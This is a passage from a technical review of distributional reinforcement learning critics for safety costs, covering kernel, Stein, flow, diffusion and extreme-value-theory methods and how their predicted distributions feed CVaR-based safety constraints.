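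The targets affect the prediction only through the last term, which is a plain average over the targets. Training on one next state at a time therefore leads to the correct mixture over next states, as with cross-entropy.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the loss can detect. With k(x, y) = −|x − y|^β and β = 2, the loss depends only on the difference between the means, so it cannot distinguish the running example from a cost that is always 10. For β between 0 and 2, the loss is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove that the Bellman update shrinks the discrepancy by a factor of γ^(β/2). At β = 1 the loss is the energy distance, which GMAC uses to train its mixtures. The Gaussian kernel also distinguishes all distributions, but the Bellman update is not a contraction under it. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues still used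 it because a sum of Gaussian kernels with h from 1 to 10 gave the best scores on the six Atari games they used for tuning.

These kernels could fail badly on safety costs. If a particle is at 0 and its target is at 100, their similarity at h = 10 is exp(−1000), so the gradient that should move the particle is practically zero. A programmer would have to rescale the costs or use much wider kernels. Even then, rare events add little to the loss. If a critic misses a cost that has probability 0.01 and lies far from its particles, the loss is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 per Gaussian kernel, whether the missed cost is 308 or 3,000.

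Nguyen-Tang and colleagues tested distribution accuracy directly on a chain of up to 15 states. Each forward move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise sent the agent back to the start with a reward of −1. Reaching the end gave a reward of 1. They compared 30 learned particles with 10,000 simulated runs. All methods predicted the mean well, but the Gaussian kernel came much closer to the true higher moments than quantile regression or the kernel −|x − y|^β, both of which underestimated them. This is encouraging because higher moments depend heavily on the tails. However, discounted returns in this chain lie between −10 and 1, so the test did not include the distant costs that cause trouble for narrow kernels.

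On 55 Atari games, the method had a mean score of 1,969% of the human baseline, compared with 902% for QR-DQN and 701% for C51, which use the same network design. This was a record for agents trained on a single machine. Its median, 213%, was only 20 percentage points above QR-DQN's, so a few games with very high scores account for most of the gain in the mean. FQF, a later quantile method, had a higher median, 272%. Like the earlier Atari comparisons, this one did not measure the accuracy of the tails.

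### Events rarer than one particle

A set of K equally weighted particles can represent only probabilities that are multiples of 1/K. With 128 particles, an event whose true probability is 0.005 is assigned either zero probability or at least 0.0078. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) try to remove this limit by learning a smooth density that can be sampled as many times as needed.

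The network learns the density's score, the slope of its logarithm, which points towards more probable values. Since the score may not exist for a distribution with sharp spikes, the network learns it for versions of the distribution blurred by Gaussian noise of many sizes σ. Each training step computes a Bellman target y = c + γz′, adds noise to get y + σε, where ε is a standard Gaussian draw, and trains the network to output −ε/σ at that point. The average of −ε/σ at a given point is the score of the blurred distribution there.

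A second loss connects neighbouring states. For a transition with a single possible outcome, the Bellman equation for scores is

score of (s, a) at y with noise σ = (1/γ) × score of (s′, a′) at (y − c)/γ with noise σ/γ.

Discounting multiplies noise as well as costs by γ, so noise of size σ/γ at the next state becomes noise of size σ at the current state. When Haußmann and Kandemir removed this loss, errors rose significantly on four of eight small test problems and fell significantly on none.

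To draw a sample, a program starts from a very wide Gaussian and works through decreasing noise levels σ_n. At each level it updates

z ← z + h × score(z, σ_n) + √h × ξ, with h = σ_n² − σ_{n+1}²,

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. This is slow, so the method also keeps a set of particles for quick decisions. It moves them by Stein variational gradient descent, in which each particle follows a weighted average of the scores at nearby particles while a repulsive term keeps the particles apart. Without the repulsion the particles collapsed together, and on two test problems the error grew 29-fold and 204-fold.

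### The rare-event chain

Haußmann and Kandemir designed a small problem to test the method on rare catastrophes. An agent chooses between a safe and a risky action. The risky action usually leads to a state that gives a reward of about 3 per step forever, but with probability p it leads to one that gives about −4. The safe action leads to about 2.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are about 60, −80 and 50, respectively. A second reward adds another dimension to each return. In the harder version, the agent passes through two uneventful states before the outcome is decided, so the critic must propagate the risk back to earlier states by bootstrapping.

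The table shows results for p = 0.005 in this harder version. The returns are rewards, so the tail is the lower end. The third column gives the absolute log ratio of the predicted to the true probability of catastrophe. The last column gives the share of correct choices when the probability of catastrophe had to stay below a threshold.

| Critic | CVaR error at α = 0.001 | CVaR error at α = 0.01 | Log error in probability | Correct choices |
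|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein method, 100,000 draws | 6.9 | 9.7 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Stein method, 128 particles | 83 | 52 | 6.5 | 56% |
| Energy distance, 128 particles | 71 | 53 | 4.8 | 71% |
| Gaussian kernel, 128 particles | 120 | 56 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Quantile critic, 1,000 quantiles | 62 | 10 | 1.8 | 71% |

A log error of 0.16 means the sampler's probability was wrong by a factor of about 1.2. The Gaussian kernel's error of 8.5 is the highest value the measure gives for a prediction of zero. At α = 0.001, a critic that misses the catastrophe completely has a CVaR error of about 125, and one with a single particle at the catastrophe has an error near 1. The energy distance's average error of 71 is about what a critic would average if it had that particle a little less than half the time.

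The quantile critic's error of 62 at α = 0.001 is more surprising. Its task was easier because it trained only on the reward being tested, and about five of its 1,000 quantiles should have represented the catastrophe. Evidently, training can misplace the quantiles even when there are enough of them.

Across six versions of the chain, the sampler beat the best 128-particle critic in all 60 comparisons on rare events, although Haußmann and Kandemir did not test these differences for statistical significance. Against 512-particle critics, which needed comparable computation, it won 40 of 60 comparisons. With 2,048 particles, a critic trained on a Wasserstein loss also located the catastrophe, reducing the CVaR error at α = 0.001 to 0.30, compared with the sampler's 6.9. The sampler still estimated the catastrophe's probability better, but it spread the catastrophic returns too widely. When the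 score network was trained directly on samples from the true distribution, the standard deviation it gave the rare peak was 13 to 15 times the true value.

Learning is also easier on the chain than on a robot. Each update samples many next states from the chain's known transition probabilities, so the rare branch appears in the targets at close to its true frequency. A robot's stored transitions would contain no evidence of a catastrophe until the robot had experienced one, or something close to one.

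### Costs with exact values

The sampler works poorly when many outcomes have exactly the same value, as is often the case with safety costs, many of which are exactly 0. Between two values that many outcomes share, the slope of the blurred score grows in proportion to 1/σ⁴ as the noise level σ shrinks, and a network cannot fit such an abrupt change.

Haußmann and Kandemir observed the problem in a grid world where an agent gathers resources and may die in an attack. With an attack probability of 0.1, the sampler's estimate of the probability of death was off by a factor of 2.7, and 80% of the choices it made under a limit on that probability were wrong. With 128 particles, the method had an error of 3% and made no wrong choices.

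They therefore propose a rule that uses the particles when clusters are far apart relative to their widths and the sampler's draws otherwise. The rule works for common outcomes but not for rare ones. In the rare-event chain, a single particle at the catastrophe would be far enough from the rest for the rule to select the particles, which would give the catastrophe a probability of 1/128 instead of 0.005. The chain experiment avoided this by always using the sampler. A cost distribution with 99.5% of its probability at exactly 0 and the rest at exactly 100 would be hard to represent with either particles or sampler draws.

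Computation is another obstacle. Haußmann and Kandemir used 512 noise levels in several of their other tests. At that number, drawing 100,000 samples for one state and action requires 51 million evaluations of the score network. On robot control tasks, they used only 64 particles and no sampler, so the smallest probability that the critic could represent was 1.6%.

### Turning noise into costs

The Stein method learns a density and then samples from it. A generative critic learns the sampling process itself, taking random noise as input and returning a possible cost. The simplest kind is a normalizing flow, which applies an invertible function g to a Gaussian draw x. Its density at a cost z is

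p(z) = φ(x) / |g′(x)|, with x = g⁻¹(z),

so it can train by cross-entropy on samples from the Bellman target, as a mixture critic does. Each draw requires one pass through the network. If g is increasing, the u-quantile of cost is g(Φ⁻¹(u)), and CVaR is the average of g over the highest α fraction of the noise. The 2025 paper on flow models mentioned earlier uses this kind of critic.

Exact costs are a problem here too. In the running example, g would have to be almost flat at 0 for the lowest 90% of the noise and then jump to 100. Under cross-entropy, the density at 0 could grow without limit, as it can when a mixture component narrows.

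In flow matching, the network learns a velocity that gradually carries each draw from noise at time 0 to a possible return at time 1, instead of mapping noise to a return with a single function. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, train their Distributional Flow Critic by forming a Bellman target y and mixing it with a noise draw x to get (1 − t)x + ty at a random time t. The network's target at that point is the straight-line velocity, y − x.

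The running example shows why sampling takes several steps. At time 0, the noise carries no information about which cost the draw will reach, so the best prediction is the average velocity, 10 − x. One full step at this velocity would take every draw to 10, shrinking the distribution to its mean. With many small steps, the draws gradually separate, and about nine in ten reach 0 while the others reach 100. Drawing 32 samples with ten steps each requires 320 network evaluations.

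Training an actor through this process would require computing gradients through every step, which Chen and colleagues describe as slow and unstable. They instead use two critics. The flow critic produces target samples, and a second critic, the only one the actor needs, learns with the quantile Huber loss to turn noise into returns in a single step.

The printed algorithm omits a sorting step that would be crucial for a safety critic. It compares the second network's outputs with the targets at fixed quantile levels, but each output comes from an independent noise draw. Without sorting, every output would train equally on high and low levels. The average pinball loss over all levels is half the absolute error, which the median minimizes. In the running example, every output would then move towards 0, and the critic would no longer predict the costly episodes. With sorting, the highest outputs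 train on the highest levels, so the critic can still represent the tail. The actor uses only the average output, so scores on reward tasks might not reveal such an error.

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on 73 tasks in which an agent first learns from a fixed dataset. The tasks include guiding simulated robots through mazes and moving objects with robot arms. They kept the actor from an existing method, Flow Q-Learning, but replaced its critic, which predicts only the mean. The new version had the highest average score of the seven methods in 12 of 13 groups of tasks. The success rate rose from 79% to 88% on one set of large mazes and from 29% to 41% on a block-moving task with two cubes.

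In their ablation, the flow critic alone was unstable, and its results varied greatly between random seeds. A distributional critic without the flow component trained reliably but performed only slightly better than Flow Q-Learning. Combining the two components therefore seems to matter for reward. Haußmann and Kandemir also mention Value Flows (2026), another flow critic for a single return.

### Diffusion critics and accumulated errors

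Diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise step by step, can also serve as critics. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary diffusion critic eventually predicts a Gaussian, whatever the true distribution. Each update adds a small fitting error, and bootstrapping sums the discounted errors of many updates. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a Gaussian. If each update adds an error with variance 1, the total variance approaches 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99.

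They illustrate this by repeatedly fitting a critic to r + γZ, starting from a distribution with several peaks. The ordinary diffusion critic lost the peaks, while their method kept them. This example exaggerates the danger because r and γ are fixed and no new randomness enters, so the true peaks move closer together with every update while fitting errors accumulate. In most tasks, random transitions keep creating new differences between outcomes.

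Haußmann and Kandemir found a similar build-up of variance in their sampler and reduced it by rescaling the draws to match the mean and standard deviation of the Bellman targets. With this correction, the learned distribution still included the catastrophe in their chain after bootstrapping, so the collapse is a risk but not inevitable.

Ding and colleagues avoid it by learning the quantile function. Their diffusion bridge is a path that starts at a quantile level, such as 0.9, and ends at the corresponding quantile of the return. At each point along the path, a network receives the current position, the time, the level, the state and the action, and predicts the endpoint. With a single step, the method would be very similar to IQN. Additional steps refine the prediction, but they multiply the number of network evaluations, and the actor's gradient has to pass through all of them. Ding and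 colleagues also correct for the endpoint error caused by using few steps.

Training uses the quantile Huber loss, which compares each predicted quantile with all the Bellman targets. A second loss, the anchor loss, sorts the targets and trains each predicted quantile on the target at the same quantile level. The anchor loss makes training less noisy, but Ding and colleagues warn against using it alone because it is biased when there are few targets.

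Random transitions cause a larger bias that more targets cannot remove, because the targets for a stored transition all come from one next state. In the corridor example, the 0.95-quantile of the cost return is 95. The anchor at this level is 5 for the 80% of transitions that lead to the corridor, and 95 for the 20% that lead to the room. With a Huber threshold of 1, the anchor loss alone would train the prediction towards about 5. The quantile loss raises it again, so the final error depends on the balance between the two losses.

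To counter overestimated rewards, the critic discards its highest quantiles and averages the rest. This step also needs to change before the method can predict costs, because a cost critic's highest quantiles represent the highest-cost outcomes, and discarding them would make a policy look safer than it is.

Ding and colleagues report that the bridge critic, combined with two standard actor-critic algorithms, earned higher returns on simulated robots than earlier distributional critics did.

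### Accurate distributions and high rewards

Haußmann and Kandemir measured reward and the accuracy of the critic's predicted return distribution on four simulated robots. They froze each trained policy, ran 1,000 simulations from each of up to 64 starting points, and compared the simulated returns with the critic's predictions. They calculated the error as the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions after aligning their means, divided by the standard deviation of the simulated returns.

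| Robot | Stein critic: return / error | Energy-distance critic: return / error | IQN: return / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,720 / 0.43 | 10,098 / 0.52 | 9,219 / 1.05 |
| Walker2d | 5,514 / 0.92 | 5,609 / 2.08 | 5,083 / 3.99 |
| Hopper | 2,187 / 2.25 | 2,180 / 21.26 | 2,019 / 10.36 |
| Ant | 2,429 / 0.59 | 2,928 / 0.49 | 2,411 / 0.73 |

A high return is weak evidence that a critic's predicted distribution is correct. On Hopper, the Stein and energy-distance critics led to almost the same return, although one had nine times the distribution error of the other. Soft Actor-Critic with an ordinary critic, which predicts no distribution, also reached a return of 2,187. On HalfCheetah, the critic with the most accurate distribution led to the lowest return of the three.

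Even the best of these critics may be too inaccurate for a safety constraint. Its error over the whole distribution is 0.43 standard deviations, so its estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 could be wrong by up to 1.4 standard deviations, in addition to any error in the mean. For the Stein critic on Hopper, this limit is 7.1 standard deviations.

The evidence on distributions with several peaks is better, but it comes mainly from small problems with known answers. On four such problems, Haußmann and Kandemir's particles matched the correct probability of each peak to within one particle. On a problem with two peaks, a score network trained at a single noise level assigned 32% of the probability to the wrong peak, compared with 5.6% for a network trained at many levels.

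None of the experiments in these five papers trained an actor to keep a separate safety cost within a budget. In the closest experiments, by Haußmann and Kandemir, the critic evaluated fixed policies, and its estimates were used to make choices under a limit on the probability of catastrophe or death. In the resource-gathering task with an attack probability of 0.02, their particle critic led to the wrong choice in 13% of cases, compared with 41% for the best competing particle critic.

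## Heavy tails and extreme value theory

A critic learns the frequency of a rare cost mainly from samples that contain it. If a safety limit concerns costs larger than any observed, the critic has to extrapolate, and the flexible critics described above have no reliable rule for doing so. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides such a rule: replace the far end of the distribution with a simple curve fitted to moderately large costs.

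### When CVaR is finite

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The most dangerous kind is a power law, where this probability eventually falls like (b/x)^k for some positive b and k. Doubling x then always divides the probability by 2^k. With k = 2, costs above 200 are a quarter as common as costs above 100, whereas under an exponential distribution with mean 10 they are about 22,000 times rarer than costs above 100.

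Extreme value theory describes such a tail by its shape, ξ = 1/k. The p-th moment is finite only if p is below 1/ξ, so the mean is finite for ξ < 1 and the variance for ξ < 1/2. VaR is always finite. For non-negative costs, CVaR is finite exactly when the mean is. In the earlier example, where costs exceed any level x above 10 with probability (10/x)², ξ is 1/2. The mean is 20 and CVaR at α = 0.01 is 200, but the variance is infinite, so a Gaussian critic has no finite variance to learn and the contraction argument fails for the 2-Wasserstein distance. If the probability were 10/x instead, every CVaR would be infinite, but sample estimates would not reveal this because the average of any finite sample is finite.

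A tail can be heavier than a Gaussian's without being a power law. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a distribution with such tails, and with all moments finite, to model the gap between a critic's prediction and its Bellman target.

Discounting does not remove a power-law tail. Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2022), in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*, prove that the discounted return exists under a very weak condition, which holds even for many rewards with an infinite mean. They also identify cases in which the return has a power-law tail. When step costs are independent and share the tail (b/x)^k, a very high total nearly always comes from a single huge cost. The total's tail therefore keeps the exponent k, and the total is about 1/(1 − γ^k) times as likely as a single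 step's cost to exceed a very high level. This factor is about 50 for k = 2 and γ = 0.99.

Common safety benchmarks can produce rare, large costs but not a true power law, because their step costs are bounded. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, a 1,000-step episode can cost at most 1,000. Gerstenberg and colleagues point to insurance and finance as fields where heavy-tailed rewards matter.

### Where flexible critics stop

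A histogram critic gives zero probability to any cost beyond its last bin, as does a quantile or particle critic to any cost above its highest value. If the cost exceeds x with probability (10/x)² for x ≥ 10, a perfectly trained critic with 200 quantiles has its two highest values at 115 and 200. It estimates CVaR at α = 0.01 as 158, when the true value is 200. At α = 0.001 the true CVaR is 632, but the critic's estimate is its highest quantile, 200.

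Storing every observed cost does not solve the problem, because with 1,000 observed episodes the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.001 is the worst observed cost, and it cannot rise at smaller α. A Gaussian mixture assigns some probability to unseen costs, but this probability soon falls far too fast as the cost grows, as the earlier comparison at a cost of 400 showed.

### Peaks over threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps the existing model for costs up to a threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, y = x − u, of costs above it. The probability that an excess is larger than y is

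(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or exp(−y/σ) if ξ = 0,

where σ is a positive scale. A positive shape gives a power law and a shape of 0 gives an exponential tail. A negative shape gives a tail that ends at u − σ/ξ. The method is semiparametric, because the body of the distribution can have any form while two parameters describe the tail.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem motivates the choice of this family. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises towards the upper end of the distribution. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ, the excesses over a higher threshold v also follow one, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(v − u).

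Let p be the probability of exceeding u. The probability of exceeding u + y is p times the expression above. Setting this product equal to α and solving for y gives

VaR_α = u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1),

or u + σ ln(p/α) for ξ = 0. The formula applies when α is smaller than p. To get CVaR, add the mean excess over VaR. A generalized Pareto distribution has mean σ/(1 − ξ), and the excesses over VaR have scale σ + ξ(VaR_α − u), so

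CVaR_α = VaR_α + (σ + ξ(VaR_α − u)) / (1 − ξ), for ξ < 1.

Suppose p = 5% of episodes have a cost above u = 50, and the excesses have scale 20. At α = 0.01, p/α is 5. With shape 0.5, VaR is 50 + 40 × (√5 − 1) = 99.4, and CVaR is 99.4 + 44.7/0.5 = 189. With shape 0, VaR is 50 + 20 ln 5 = 82, and CVaR is 102. The table also covers two more shapes and a smaller tail mass.

| Shape ξ | VaR at α = 0.01 | CVaR at α = 0.01 | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
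|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 72 | 78 | 86 |
| 0 | 82 | 102 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 189 | 576 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 974 | 7,542 |

CVaR depends strongly on the shape parameter ξ, which is hard to estimate. With k excesses, the standard error of its maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.34 for a true shape of 0.5 and 20 excesses. With the scale held at 20, CVaR at α = 0.01 is about 120 when the shape is one standard error below its true value and about 580 when it is one standard error above.

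A higher threshold leaves fewer excesses and makes this error larger, but with a lower one the Pareto curve may no longer fit. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) warn in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that the resulting bias can be significant unless the threshold is very high.

Extrapolation also assumes that moderately bad episodes resemble the worst ones. Under the earlier policy, an episode's cost is about 7 with probability 0.99 and about 308 with probability 0.01. If a sample includes no high-cost episodes, all its costs are near 7, and no curve fitted to them would predict 308. On a bounded benchmark, extrapolation can instead overestimate the tail. With shape 0.5 in the example above, 81 of the 576 units of CVaR at α = 0.001 come from fitted costs above 1,000, which no episode could reach.

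The fitted tail also connects CVaR to the probability of exceeding the budget. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* assumes a generalized Pareto tail for this purpose. If CVaR equals the budget, the formulas above give an exceedance probability of α(1 − ξ)^(1/ξ), or α/e for ξ = 0. At α = 0.1, this is 3.7% for an exponential tail and 2.5% for shape 0.5. Violations are rarer under the heavier tail because each one is larger on average.

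### A critic with a Pareto tail

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a generalized Pareto tail to a quantile critic. The method negates rewards, so bad outcomes are in the upper tail. For each state and action, the critic predicts quantiles, and additional outputs give the shape and scale of the tail above the 0.96-quantile.

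To form a Bellman target, the algorithm draws from the next state's ordinary quantiles with probability 0.96. Otherwise it adds a random excess from the Pareto tail to the 0.96-quantile. It then discounts the result, subtracts the current reward, and trains the quantiles on this target. The actor minimizes CVaR at α = 0.05.

The method fits the tail parameters by maximum likelihood to samples from the critic's own quantiles above level 0.96. This can smooth noisy quantiles and extend them to larger values, but it adds no evidence about rare events, because any catastrophe missing from the critic's quantiles will also be missing from the samples used to fit the tail.

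Somavaji NS and colleagues argue that the Pareto tail reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. Their formulas give a 33-fold reduction at level 0.99, but they assume equal numbers of observations for both methods, although only 4% of observations lie above the threshold. Correcting for this reduces the factor to 1.3, and even that assumes the threshold quantile is known exactly. A fitted tail can still reduce variance because all the excesses help to estimate its two parameters, but that gain is not measured by this comparison.

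The experiments used rewards with random penalties and had no separate cost budget. For example, a simulated cheetah had a 5% chance of losing 50 points on each step that it ran too fast. The experiments compared the Pareto-tail method with three other risk-averse algorithms with the same critic architecture, using five trained agents per method. Each cell in the table gives the Pareto-tail method's result, followed by the best competing result on that measure. The last column is the 1-Wasserstein distance between predicted and simulated returns.

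| Robot | Share of steps in the risky region | Total reward | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% / 16.6% | 1,502 / 1,522 | 14.9 / 37.6 |
| Hopper | 3.7% / 11.1% | 257 / 374 | 0.6 / 28.8 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% / 14.8% | 173 / 588 | 3.3 / 22.0 |

The method avoided the risky regions but earned considerably less reward on two of the three robots. In a navigation task with one large hazard, its agents never entered the hazard, while the best competitor's agents spent 11% of their time there.

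It is less clear that better tail modelling caused the improvement. Each critic predicted the returns of its own policy, and a policy that avoids random penalties has more predictable returns. The penalties were also not very rare over a whole run. At γ = 0.99, the discounted count of penalties for a cheetah that always runs too fast has mean 5 and standard deviation 1.5, and its distribution is far from a power law.

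The results also depended heavily on the threshold. When Somavaji NS and colleagues lowered it from level 0.96 to 0.90 on HalfCheetah, the share of risky steps rose from 2.9% to 35%. They attribute this to a poorer Pareto approximation at the lower level.

### Optimizing the CVaR of whole episodes

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use no critic. Their algorithm, POTPG, fits the tail to the total costs of complete episodes and adjusts the policy to reduce the resulting CVaR:

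1. Run n episodes with the current policy and record their total costs.
2. Choose a threshold, fit the Pareto tail and calculate CVaR from the formula.
3. Change one policy parameter slightly, run n more episodes with the same random numbers, and calculate CVaR again with the same threshold.
4. Repeat step 3 for every parameter, and use the differences as the gradient.

The program tries 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the observed costs and looks for the lowest one above which the Pareto fit still passes a statistical test. If no threshold passes, it averages the worst observed costs instead. It rejects fits with a shape parameter above 0.9, since CVaR grows without limit as the shape parameter approaches 1.

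In a controlled test, Davar and colleagues drew costs from a generalized Pareto distribution whose scale depended on a single policy parameter. They set α = 0.002 and used 2,000 costs per update, so the ordinary CVaR estimate relied on four observations, while POTPG could use between 40 and 420. POTPG approached the best policy parameter faster for all three shape parameters tested (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), with the largest advantage for the heaviest tail. This is the most favourable case for the method, because excesses over every threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly.

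In the second, more realistic test, a bank has sold an option that lets the buyer purchase a stock at a fixed price in 26 weeks. Each week the bank can buy the stock and other options to offset its risk, but the options are expensive. The policy's only parameter is the hedge ratio, the share of one type of risk, called gamma, that the bank offsets. The aim is to minimize the CVaR of the final shortfall at α = 0.001. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each candidate ratio and estimated that the best ratio is 0.5991, with a CVaR of 40.37.

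They then ran POTPG and the ordinary method 100 times each, with either 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update. With 1,000 paths, the ordinary estimate of CVaR is the single worst outcome. POTPG had much smaller errors in both the hedge ratio and CVaR, and its advantage was greater with fewer paths. Neither method converged exactly to the best ratio, because both CVaR estimates are biased in finite samples.

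The hedging test estimated the tail from the mean m and variance S² of the excesses, which Davar and colleagues found more stable than maximum likelihood. The estimated shape is then

½ × (1 − m²/S²),

which is always below 1/2. The estimator would therefore understate the shape of a tail with infinite variance, however much data it had. It probably did little harm here, since the simulated log-returns have tails that decay exponentially.

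POTPG is also impractical for neural networks, because a policy with 10,000 parameters would need 10,001 batches of episodes for each update. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoid this by differentiating the CVaR formula through the simulated costs, which gives the gradient for all parameters from one batch. They hold the threshold fixed during differentiation and keep the empirical CVaR as a fallback. Under normal conditions in their hedging tests, networks trained this way behaved much like those trained on empirical CVaR, but they had lower losses in extreme scenarios. The method still uses the moment estimator, so the limit of 1/2 on the shape parameter remains.

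The hedging results are the best evidence that extreme value theory can improve a learned policy, because Davar and colleagues could check the answer by brute force. But both methods minimize only tail risk, rather than maximizing a separate reward subject to a cost budget.

### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do use a budget. Their algorithm, EVO, extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy and keeps the predicted mean cost within the budget. EVO adds a safety margin from a fitted Pareto tail:

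mean cost + q ≤ d,

where q is a quantile of the excesses over the mean. If μ is the fraction of episodes at or below the mean, EVO uses the quantile of the excesses at level ν/(1 − μ). The parameter ν sets how far into the tail the constraint reaches. Suppose the mean is 15, 40% of episodes cost more, and the excesses have scale 8 and shape 0. With ν = 0.2, q is the median excess, 8 ln 2 = 5.5, and EVO compares 20.5 with the budget. In the terms used here, this is a limit on VaR at α = 0.2.

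EVO also fits a Pareto tail to unusually high rewards. It replays each stored sample with a probability proportional to the sum of the sample's levels in the reward and cost tails, which makes extreme samples appear more often in training. Gao and colleagues do not describe any weights to correct for this, so value estimates could be too high for both reward and cost.

The EVO experiments used four navigation and four speed-limit tasks, with six seeds, ten million training steps and a cost budget of 25. EVO's average cost quickly fell below the budget and stayed there. CPO earned a higher return on one navigation task, PointGoal, but exceeded the budget. WCSAC, the Gaussian method, exceeded it on CarCircle and HalfCheetah. EVO ranked first on seven of the eight tasks when scored by average return divided by the share of training episodes over budget, although its lead on the speed-limit tasks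 was often small. EVO took about half an hour longer to train than CPO, which needed 11.5 hours.

Gao and colleagues report "zero violations", but the learning curves show average cost, so these results do not mean that the policies are tail-safe by Tetteh and Fleming's measure. The combined score counts individual episodes, but it mixes violations with return, so a higher score could come from fewer violations or higher return.

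In the ablations, EVO still met the budget with a constant quantile constraint in place of the Pareto constraint, but its return was lower. Removing the replay priorities also reduced performance. Without samples from earlier policies, the fitted tail varied more. EVO met the budget with 10 samples for the tail fit on PointCircle and more than 20 on PointGoal. Gao and colleagues did not compare EVO with a simple adaptive margin that uses no Pareto fit, so the ablations do not show how much extreme value theory contributes.

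### Do EVO's assumptions hold?

EVO raises ν when the mean cost exceeds the budget and lowers it towards 0 when the mean cost is below the budget. At ν = 0 the margin disappears and EVO constrains only the mean cost. In the running example, the mean cost of 10 is within the budget of 25, so EVO would gradually remove the margin and accept the policy despite its CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. The rule for ν resembles the usual Lagrange multiplier update, which may explain why EVO controls average cost well.

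The Pareto approximation needs a high threshold, but EVO sets it at the mean. If costs follow an exponential distribution, 37% of episodes exceed the mean and 4% exceed the threshold used by Somavaji NS and colleagues. In the running example, every excess over the mean is 90. Maximum likelihood then has no solution, because a Pareto curve that ends at 90 can have an arbitrarily high density there. Gao and colleagues found that the Pareto distribution fitted their training data better than a Gaussian, but a Gaussian is a weak baseline for skewed costs. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones, and suggest transforming the data to widen the gap.

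The proof that EVO lowers the probability of constraint violation holds only for exponential costs. It uses the same shape and scale parameters for the total cost and for its excess over the mean, but the scale of the excesses changes with the threshold unless the shape is 0, which is the exponential case.

A separate theorem guarantees that the expected cost stays within budget if the margin, whatever its source, is at least as large as the possible error in predicting the effect of an update. With γ = 0.99 and the update limit used in the tests, the bound on this error can reach about 1,400 times the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. If that change is only 0.02, the required margin is 28, more than the whole budget. The adaptive rule for ν does not enforce such a margin.

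The theorem behind the Pareto tail also assumes independent costs from one fixed distribution. EVO's policy changes with every update, and its tail fit includes samples from earlier policies. These old samples make the current tail look too heavy if earlier policies were more dangerous, or too light if the policy has recently become more dangerous.

To correct for the policy change, EVO multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's. Standard importance sampling leaves the cost unchanged and weights the sample by this ratio. Both give the right mean, but multiplying the costs gives the wrong tail. Suppose a risky action always costs 100, all other actions cost 0, and the new policy takes the risky action with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1. The true cost is now 100 with probability 0.05, but EVO's correction gives 50 with probability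 0.1. The mean is 5 in both cases, but CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100 under the true distribution and 50 after the correction. Weighting a whole episode correctly would also require the product of the ratios at every step, but EVO's formula uses only one. The ablation found that old samples make the tail fit less variable, but it did not test whether the fit is accurate for the current policy.

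## Turning the predicted distribution into a safety constraint

A predicted cost distribution makes an agent safer only if it changes how the actor trains. The designer has to reduce the distribution to one number to compare with the budget. CVaR is a more common choice than the one in EVO, which uses the mean plus a margin from a Pareto tail.

### What each limit permits

Besides CVaR, a designer can limit the mean cost, a quantile of the cost, or the probability of exceeding the budget. The quantile and probability limits are equivalent, because VaR at tail mass α is at most d exactly when at most a fraction α of episodes have a cost above d. The table applies these limits to four policies, with a budget of 25 and α = 0.1. All other episodes have a cost of 0.

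| Costly episodes | Mean cost | Probability of exceeding 25 | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | Mean, probability |
| 20% cost 30 | 6 | 20% | 30 | Mean |
| 8% cost 400 | 32 | 8% | 320 | Probability |
| 0.25% cost 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.25% | 25 | All |

The CVaR limit is the strictest. A policy that meets it also meets the mean limit, because CVaR is never below the mean. The policy also meets the probability limit, because if a tenth or more of its episodes went over budget, the worst tenth would average more than the budget. The probability limit doesn't depend on the size of a violation, so the policy with 8% costly episodes would still meet it if each of them cost 400,000. Even the CVaR limit allows the rare cost of 1,000, because the worst tenth contains 39 zero-cost episodes for each costly one.

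If the designer cares about a single kind of catastrophe, a limit on the mean cost can be enough. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) gives a catastrophic state a cost of 1 and ends the episode there. Without discounting, the mean cost is then the probability of catastrophe, which an ordinary critic can predict.

### One training step

With a quantile cost critic, a typical training step has five parts:

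1. Draw stored transitions and train the critic by bootstrapping.
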